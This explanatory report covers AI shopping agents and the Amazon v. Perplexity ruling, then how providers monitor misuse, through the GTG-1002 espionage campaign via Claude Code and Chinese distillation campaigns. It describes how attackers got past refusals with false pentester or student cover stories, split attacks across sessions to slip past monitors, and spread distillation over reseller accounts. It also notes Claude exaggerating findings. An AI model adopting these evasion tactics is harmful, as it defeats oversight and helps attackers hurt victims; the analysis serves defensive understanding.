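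If signing became mandatory in practice, an archive or a two-person startup that Cloudflare left off its list could lose access to much of the web. Cloudflare alone decided to revoke Perplexity's verified status. Still, sites that recognize bots by their IP addresses already depend on much the same lists, and publishing a key costs a small operator less than maintaining a block of addresses. The danger comes mainly from sites delegating their policy to a few companies, which signatures would make easier.

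### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can find and buy products on Amazon for the user. According to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

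Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome in the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user agent that Amazon could use to identify and block it. Because Amazon was determined to refuse the Assistant, Perplexity had nothing to gain from making it identifiable to Amazon.

Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf and for refusing to stop when asked.

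In its appeal brief, Perplexity answered that an agent directed by a customer acts no differently from a customer using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. Perplexity also said that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

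The two companies were arguing partly about whose identity should count. Amazon had no complaint about the customer, who had a valid account and password. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that Amazon's block targeted only the software the customer had chosen.

### From injunction to reversal

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, so Amazon had to show that Perplexity accessed Amazon's servers and did so without permission.

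On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She thought the question was close but found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained.

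Her main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power was a rival social network that collected data from Facebook with its users' consent. The court held that Power needed authorization from both the users and Facebook once Facebook had revoked its permission. By that reasoning, Perplexity also needed more than a customer's consent.

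The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction on March 17, the day it was due to take effect. Stockopedia reports that at a hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

On August 4 the court rejected that account and vacated the injunction. The law firm WSGR divides the reasoning into two questions. The first is whether Perplexity communicated directly with Amazon's servers. It did not, because only the browser on the user's computer requested pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the browser and sent back instructions.

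The second question was whether Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to gain access. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, "by themselves", amount to entering Amazon's computers. The opinion, quoted in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, also said the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the offender under a law that applies to people and companies.

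The judges in Amazon's case found no access by Perplexity, so they did not reach the question of authorization. This let them distinguish *Power Ventures* without overruling it, because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had spent most of its analysis on authorization.

The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, which requires courts to resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were guilty of unauthorized access, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to make criminals of people who use a browser to shop. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that they also found a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

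On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on September 10.

### What the ruling leaves open

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) overstates the ruling when it concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The court ruled on two statutes, at a preliminary stage, and said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. WSGR lists several other claims a site might bring, including trespass and breach of the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works. The ruling also does not require Amazon to let the Assistant in, so Amazon can keep trying to block it.

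The court says in a footnote that Amazon may also enforce its terms of service against its own customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor, discusses the footnote in comments on McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may be liable. Techdirt expects the likely public backlash to discourage Amazon from suing shoppers. Amazon could close their accounts instead, but Wu found nothing in the record suggesting it had done so to anyone for using the Assistant.

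The ruling may not protect agents that run on the provider's computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, browses on its own virtual computer, so its requests to a shop come from the provider's computers. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a provider with more control over its agent could be the one accessing the site. Two agents running the same errand for the same customer could therefore have different legal positions because of where the browser runs.

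Wu considers location a poor test and would ask whom the agent was acting for. Under Wu's rule, courts would presume that a provider shares its user's authorization unless the provider used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. This fits the customer's view, but a shop could not easily apply the rule when a request arrives, because the shop never sees the user's instruction. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests on its own servers and obtain the rest of the evidence through a lawsuit.

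### Amazon's next steps

Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling applies only to the record the judges had.

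The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant, and Meta had declined. Customers who sent Muse to the store now saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's terms.

Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that passwords and payment methods go into secure storage and that Muse cannot see them. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, an objection that would apply even to a well-behaved agent that signed its requests. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI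 as well.

Wu notes that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers, so Amazon both operates shopping agents and runs a site that other companies' agents visit. Other companies are negotiating access. Shopify has built checkouts for AI agents, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have published a protocol that lets shops sell to agents. Agents have a good reason to identify themselves in such arrangements.

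### Telling an agent from a shopper

If Muse did not identify itself, Amazon must have recognized it some other way, so detection is possible in at least some cases. Detecting an agent that acts for a shopper is harder than detecting a crawler, though, because a crawler that visits tens of thousands of sites behaves unlike any shopper.

An agent like Comet's sends its requests from the customer's own computer and internet address. It uses a real browser, logged in to a real account, to look for something the customer wants. It may open no more pages on an errand than the customer would have. Blocking suspicious addresses or high volumes of requests would not catch it.

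The remaining evidence is how the visitor acts on each page. The Assistant waits for instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its pauses might differ from a person's, and its pointer might move in straighter lines. A provider could hide both differences by adding random delays and curves. Some people also look automated to a detector, because a password manager fills in their forms instantly or they navigate by keyboard or screen reader. A customer may also choose a product personally and then ask the agent to handle the checkout, so neither "human" nor "agent" describes the whole visit.

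Even a good detector would interrupt many human shoppers while agents are rare. Suppose a store gets 1,000,000 visits a day, 5,000 of them by agents, and its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 4,500 agents and 9,950 people, so its precision, the share of flagged visits that are by agents, would be about 31%. If agents made 100,000 of the visits, precision would be about 91%.

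Agents that run in data centers are easier to detect because few shoppers connect from one, although some people who use privacy services appear to do so. The law may make agents harder for retailers to detect. WSGR concludes that providers should avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. A provider that follows this advice would move its agent onto the customer's machine, where a site has the most trouble distinguishing the agent from the customer.

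A retailer worried about fraud or stolen passwords could look for those directly, for instance by asking for confirmation when an account suddenly ships expensive goods to a new address. This check works the same way whether a person or an agent places the order, and it would not interrupt the ordinary kettle purchase. It would not satisfy a retailer that wants customers to see its advertisements, because an agent that does nothing wrong still skips them.

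## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude accounts

An AI provider sees more of its customers' behavior than a shop does, because every request passes through its computers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Investigators concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they named GTG-1002, was using the agent to break into organizations' networks.

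### How the campaign worked

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Human operators chose the targets. Software they had built divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude and combined the results. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

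Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter account for general readers, Anthropic put the human contribution at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as approving the step from finding a weakness to exploiting it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

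The activity went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, which are smaller AI systems that flag harmful requests or answers, and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

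The bans probably came too late for some victims. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to compromised networks to other teams, and banning a Claude account does not remove a back door from those networks. Anthropic did not disclose how many accounts the group used or how long it had been active before September, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the monitoring detected the group.

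### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers criticized Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organizations use these traces to check whether the same campaign has hit them. According to CyberScoop, one critic, Beaumont, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said Anthropic did not indicate how it had identified the attackers. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer.

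Anthropic's Klein told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Those recipients could check some of Anthropic's claims about the campaign, but the public could not.

The criticism casts more doubt on the claims about China's role and Claude's share of the work than on the claim that somebody misused the accounts. The first two claims depend on records that only Anthropic holds, and Anthropic sells AI for cyber defense, so it benefits from reports of capable AI attackers. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar is less damaging, because Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied mainly on open-source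 testing tools.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), contains more details that outsiders can check. It covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, names the malware of a Russian espionage group, and includes a section on indicators of compromise. Microsoft had independently described one of that group's methods in July. Anthropic also reports that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

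### A purpose that the text could not prove

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks. The operators got around this partly by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. A declared purpose like this is a form of declared identity. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* (2025) describes attackers who made similar claims to Google's Gemini models, posing as students in "capture the flag" hacking competitions.

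Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. An honest tester differs from a spy who uses the same words in having the target's permission, but that agreement is made outside the conversation. If the user pasted in a contract, Claude would only have more text from the same person. To verify permission, someone would have to contact the target, or the tester would have to prove control of the system, for instance by placing a code on it. OpenAI and Anthropic now vet some users before giving them access to their models' strongest cyber capabilities.

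Someone who tells the truth about their profession can still have an illegitimate purpose. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had infiltrated and extorted.

Attackers can also take over an identity that has already passed every check. Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software to an AI service. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A check on the customer would have found a real company with a valid account, so only the criminals' behavior could have exposed them.

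### What a request, a conversation and an account reveal

Each of GTG-1002's tasks looked legitimate on its own. Listing the services running on a server, testing whether a password works, and summarizing a database are all routine tasks for a system administrator. Done together without the owner's permission, they amount to breaking in and stealing data. A monitor's ability to detect this depends on how much of the activity it examines at once.

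A classifier that reads one request at a time can block a blatant one before the model answers, such as a request for a program that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom. But it has no information about what the user asked an hour earlier or where a password in the current request came from.

Reading a whole conversation also reveals the user's stated purpose, the target's name and the order of the steps. A monitor might detect that a supposed test has moved from finding a weakness to copying customer records. GTG-1002 limited what any one conversation could reveal by keeping the overall plan in its own software and spreading the work over many sessions. Pramod and colleagues found in tests of decomposition attacks that a monitor may recognize an attack too late even when all of it is in one conversation.

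An account's history can show how many organizations it has targeted, how fast it works and for how long. The account of a consultant testing one hospital looks very different from one probing companies and government agencies in several countries at once. Anthropic based its estimate of Claude's autonomy partly on this kind of evidence. At its peak the campaign ran several operations a second, faster than a person could. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analyzing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person.

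A longer record of requests makes it easier to tell attackers from honest penetration testers. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of testers' requests and 6% of attackers' requests. A single flag is weak evidence, but over 500 requests a tester would collect 10 flags on average and an attacker 30. If the provider investigated every account with at least 20 flags, it would investigate about 98% of the attackers and 0.3% of the testers.

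This assumes that the flags are independent. A tester's flags would cluster during a difficult job, so more honest testers would reach 20. An attacker could also split the 500 requests among 25 accounts, each of which would collect only one or two flags. Catching that requires comparing accounts. No provider can see the part of an operation that runs on a competitor's model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages.

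Counting the kinds of suspicious activity in an account would not have singled out GTG-1002. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) compares 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. GTG-1002 used 30 of the catalog's techniques. Many medium-risk attackers used about the same number, but Anthropic's scoring system gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A better sign of danger was software that let the model link the stages of an attack with little human help, and seeing those links requires a record of the stages.

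### From flags to bans

A reviewer cannot read thousands of requests for every suspicious account. A language model can summarize each conversation in a few lines, then combine the summaries into a description of the account. The reviewer might read that a customer "scanned 30 organizations and tried stolen passwords at four of them", then check this against the original records. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data from the GTG-1002 campaign.

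Summaries can introduce errors. A model might repeat the customer's cover story as fact, or leave out the detail that shows the work was authorized. Claude exaggerated its findings to the attackers, and a model working for a reviewer could do the same. A reviewer who relies on the summary alone could therefore ban an honest customer.

Checking the records takes time, though, and an automated attacker works quickly. At two requests a second, the 500 requests in the example would take just over four minutes. A provider can reduce the damage by automatically restricting a flagged account while a person decides whether to ban it, but honest customers who are flagged lose service during the review.

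### Deciding whom to block

A provider that detects harmful behavior still needs an identity to block. Finding the right one is harder when the customer is another company whose app passes on its users' requests. Suppose a tutoring app with 50,000 users sends all their questions to OpenAI through an API, the interface that lets one company's software use another's. If one user asks for help making a dangerous pathogen, OpenAI may see only that the request came from the tutoring company.

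OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out what happens next for GPT-5 and later models:

1. OpenAI classifies requests by risk.
2. If an organization repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organization loses access to GPT-5.

The warning gives an honest company time to find the person responsible. It may also give a dishonest one another week of service.

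A developer can attach a `safety_identifier` to each request. This is a stable label for one end user, such as an email address scrambled so that it does not reveal the original. OpenAI can then block one student without cutting off the other 49,999. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them.

OpenAI can also respond less severely, by delaying an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models. It says it cannot currently unblock identifiers, so a mistaken block could be permanent.

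The identifier is itself a declared identity, since OpenAI relies on the developer to assign it honestly. A blocked student could get a new identifier by opening another account with the tutoring app, which OpenAI tells developers to prevent. A dishonest developer could generate a new identifier for every request. OpenAI can therefore still cut off the whole organization after repeated violations.

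The rules for cyber misuse differ slightly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the developer supplies identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organization. The seven days here appear to be the length of the suspension, because OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access before the period ends. It acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

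### Monitoring without stored conversations

Some customers, such as law firms and hospitals, do not want an AI provider to keep their confidential material. Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. This protects the customer if someone later breaks into the provider's systems, but it removes most of the evidence that monitoring over time depends on.

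If a provider does not store conversations, reviewers cannot check whether a harmless-looking request completes an attack begun in earlier ones, and investigators cannot reconstruct a campaign as Anthropic did over ten days in September 2025. The provider has to learn what it can while it processes the request.

For these customers, OpenAI also blocks individual requests. If a classifier flags a request as suspicious, the customer may get an error instead of an answer, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived. OpenAI can still suspend a user or organization that exceeds its thresholds, which implies that it keeps some record of past flags even though it does not keep the conversations.

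A tally of flags would be enough to find the accounts in the 500-request example, but a reviewer could not tell from it whether an account's 20 flags came from an authorized hospital test or from espionage. The provider has to rely more on judging each request on its own, a check that GTG-1002's small tasks could pass. It may also refuse honest customers more often, because the classifier blocks a request before anyone can look at the context. Approval for OpenAI's vetted cyber program does not automatically include zero data retention, so a security firm that wants both must arrange them separately.

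### What the number of bans leaves out

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
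| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The nearly eightfold rise between the last two periods could reflect more abuse, more customers, better detection, stricter enforcement, or the same people repeatedly opening new accounts. Appeals succeeded about three times as often in 2026 as before, perhaps because Anthropic was banning more innocent customers or reviewing appeals more generously.

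These totals include every kind of violation, so they do not show how many accounts Anthropic banned for hacking. Anthropic's study of cyber threats covers 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but it includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to analyze the attackers' techniques. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Anthropic may also have become better at catching or documenting the dangerous ones.

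Some reports omit the number of accounts involved. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, describes banning two "clusters" of ChatGPT accounts without giving their size. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so the users had reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The location rule had failed to keep them out, and OpenAI identified them largely from what they asked for.

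A provider cannot calculate its detection rate, the share of harmful accounts it catches, from the number of accounts it bans. A provider that bans 1,000 attackers may have missed 50 others or 50,000. It will find some of them if it searches its records more closely, but not those its methods cannot recognize.

Evidence from outside the provider can help detect misuse. OpenAI began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, draws on the use of Gemini and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security business. An investigator at a victim's company may find traces of an AI-assisted attack that the AI provider never flagged.

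Such cases could provide a rough estimate of the detection rate. If outside investigators found 50 operations that had used a provider's model, and the provider had already caught 40 of them, its detection rate would be about 80%. The estimate would be too high if the investigators and the provider tended to find the same conspicuous attacks. Anthropic's published ban totals do not include the information needed for this calculation.

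Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whose access it later limited or ended for breaking its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which reports on a securities filing. The estimate covers violations of all kinds. Anthropic warned investors that the figure could change as it discovers activity it had missed, and that some customers might return through replacement accounts.

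## Copying Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Some customers break an AI provider's rules through distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The student's developer sends the teacher many requests, saves the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude without permission.

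A distillation campaign can consist entirely of harmless requests, such as math problems and programming tasks. Anthropic objects to the training that follows, which happens on the customer's computers, where Anthropic cannot observe it.

### The three campaigns

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, the company accused three Chinese AI developers of covertly copying Claude's abilities.

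| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |

Together the three made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of

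16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account.

That is not a suspicious number. A programmer who sent Claude 30 requests every working day would pass it in about a month.

A per-account limit would therefore have missed most of the copying. If Anthropic had capped every account at 1,000 exchanges, the developers could have collected all 16 million through 16,000 accounts, fewer than the 24,000 they had. A cap of 100 would have required 160,000 accounts, but it would also have stopped the programmer on the fourth day.

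The number of exchanges per account varied widely around this average, though. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts. Even with 999 accounts, it would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges on each, so a cap of 1,000 per account would have slowed it down until it opened more. Moonshot also made its accounts harder to connect by using several types of account and several routes to Claude.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

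### How resellers got around the regional ban

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. This is an identity-based control because it depends on the customer's location and ownership.

The developers avoided the country restriction by going through resellers. These businesses open many accounts for Claude and other American models, then pass on requests from customers who cannot open accounts themselves. Anthropic sees the reseller's account, with a false name and an address in a permitted country.

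One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. The reseller also mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so an account might contain a few hundred training prompts among other people's emails and programming questions.

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic explains that resellers open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Accounts obtained this way may cost very little. Even at $5 per account, as in the earlier invented example, an account that lasts for 670 exchanges adds less than one cent to the cost of each exchange, so a distiller can easily afford to replace it.

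### How Anthropic connected the accounts

Anthropic gives an approximate example of the prompts it saw. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights based on real data and supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". An analyst at a supermarket chain might write the same prompt, and no classifier should block it.

Hundreds of accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Repetition across hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts is harder to explain than repetition within one account, where a company's software often attaches the same instructions to every request. It can still be innocent if, for example, the accounts all use the same free program with a built-in prompt.

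The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek also sent synchronized traffic, which Anthropic took as a sign that software was spreading the work among them. Repeated prompts, coordinated timing and MiniMax's sudden move to the new model are all behavioral signals.

Other signals were evidence of identity. Some accounts shared payment methods, which suggests the same party was paying for them. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

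None of this came from the identities that the customers had declared. A customer can sign up under a false name, but paying for fifty accounts with one card unintentionally shows that they are connected. A more careful distiller could use a different payment method for each account and remove the revealing metadata. It would have more trouble hiding its interest in Claude's coding ability, because it needs many coding answers to train on.

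Anthropic responded with classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It also strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes fraudsters used most often. The burden of this extra verification falls on students, independent researchers and new companies.

Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, the three companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023. Sharing makes it harder for a reseller banned by one company to move to another. But if one company misreads a shared address, all three could refuse an honest customer.

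Requests alone do not always show whether distillation is honest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on adversarial distillation (2026) notes that developers sometimes authorize distillation, for example to adapt a model to the life sciences. As with penetration testers, only an agreement made outside the conversation distinguishes an authorized customer from a covert one.

### Doubts about the accusations

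Anthropic attributed each campaign to its developer with "high confidence", but outsiders cannot check this because the February post includes none of the underlying addresses, metadata or payment records. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. That is stronger support than one company's word, but it is not public evidence.

Anthropic also had reasons to publicize the campaigns. It competes with the companies it accused, and in the same post it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* cites Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, who suggested that Anthropic may have meant the disclosure to build a case against Chinese companies acquiring more chips. These motives might explain why Anthropic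 published when it did, but they do not show that the account records were wrong.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the developers gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats that gain as the central question. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges, but a few good examples can improve a student model a lot and a large number can add nothing, depending on what the model can already do.

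*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows that the benefit of more training examples varies between models. Khilar trained small models on math questions and answers from existing datasets, then tested them on school-level math problems. One model that already had the skill gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 examples and nothing more from 900, because it was only learning how to format its answers. A weaker model gained 7.5 points from 1,000 examples, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. These models were far smaller than those of DeepSeek or MiniMax, so the figures cannot be applied to the real campaigns.

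Anthropic's own tests suggest that Claude's outputs are valuable for training other models. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 on Anthropic's defenses, says that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, the working that the model writes before its answer, scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Full reasoning was therefore better training material than summaries, but measuring distillation's total contribution would require the student's score before training.

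### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed the largest to Alibaba, which made over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total. Alibaba also used some of its access to build research software, so not every exchange was collected as training data.

The campaigns differed greatly in how hard they worked each account.

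| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

The last column is calculated by dividing the published figures, assuming that each campaign's exchanges were spread over all the accounts listed. A daily limit might have caught Alibaba's accounts, but Moonshot's were less active than those of many ordinary users.

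Alibaba also attached one fixed prompt to its requests, which made them easier to link to each other. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the developers were using the same resellers. Sharing accounts in this way makes it harder to tell which developer was behind a given exchange.

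For ten days, Moonshot took ordinary requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model, forwarded them to Claude, and returned Claude's answers under Kimi's name. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who were using outside programming tools.

The relayed requests came from real people with their own purposes, so their content did not look like a distillation campaign. They also contained confidential information. For example, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company disclosed internal code and working passwords from several companies, with no way of knowing that the request was going to Anthropic. Investigating a relay also intrudes on privacy, because the provider examines conversations of people who never chose to deal with it.

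SenseTime, another Chinese developer, obtained some of Claude's answers without using the accounts. It bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up its own reselling business through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. The requests in these transcripts may have come from honest customers, and Claude answered them before the transcripts were sold, so banning the buyer's accounts would not recover the data.

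### Detecting a group from its requests

If a distiller's accounts share no cards or addresses, the provider can examine only their requests. Researchers have tested how much a provider can learn from them.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, examined requests in batches of 1,500. Their method works as follows:

1. A small language model converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
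2. The detector compares a new batch with batches of past legitimate requests and calculates how far apart they are.
3. If the distance is greater than nearly all the distances between legitimate batches, the detector raises an alarm.

The detector flagged 0.3% of legitimate batches and every batch made up entirely of attack requests. Six older methods, adapted to the same test, flagged between 7.3% and 16.8% of legitimate batches.

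Detection fell when other traffic diluted the attack. The new detector raised an alarm 93.7% of the time when attack requests made up 10% of a batch, but 59.0% of the time when they made up 5%. An alarm also does little to identify whom to ban, because a batch with 5% attack requests contains 75 of them and 1,425 legitimate ones.

Khilar tested ways to find the accounts behind a distillation campaign. The study took real users' ChatGPT conversations and added 50 simulated accounts working together, each sending no more requests than a typical user. Detectors that judged one account at a time caught essentially nothing. Detectors that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks, or roughly one a year.

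When half of each account's requests were ordinary, much as in a reseller's traffic, two of the three group detectors caught nothing and the third caught 50% to 96%.

These results overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. Among 100,000 customers, they would make up 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

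Researchers would trigger some of the false alarms. When Khilar simulated a team running a standard math test through three or ten accounts, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Researchers and distillers both send many questions on a single subject, and their requests don't show whether they will use the answers to grade Claude or to train a competitor.

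Relays may be impossible to detect this way. Khilar proved that if a campaign's requests follow the same statistical pattern as those of a group of real users, a detector can catch the campaign only by also flagging those users. Moonshot's relay may not have matched real users' pattern exactly, since one account could contain several strangers' conversations, but Khilar did not simulate that case.

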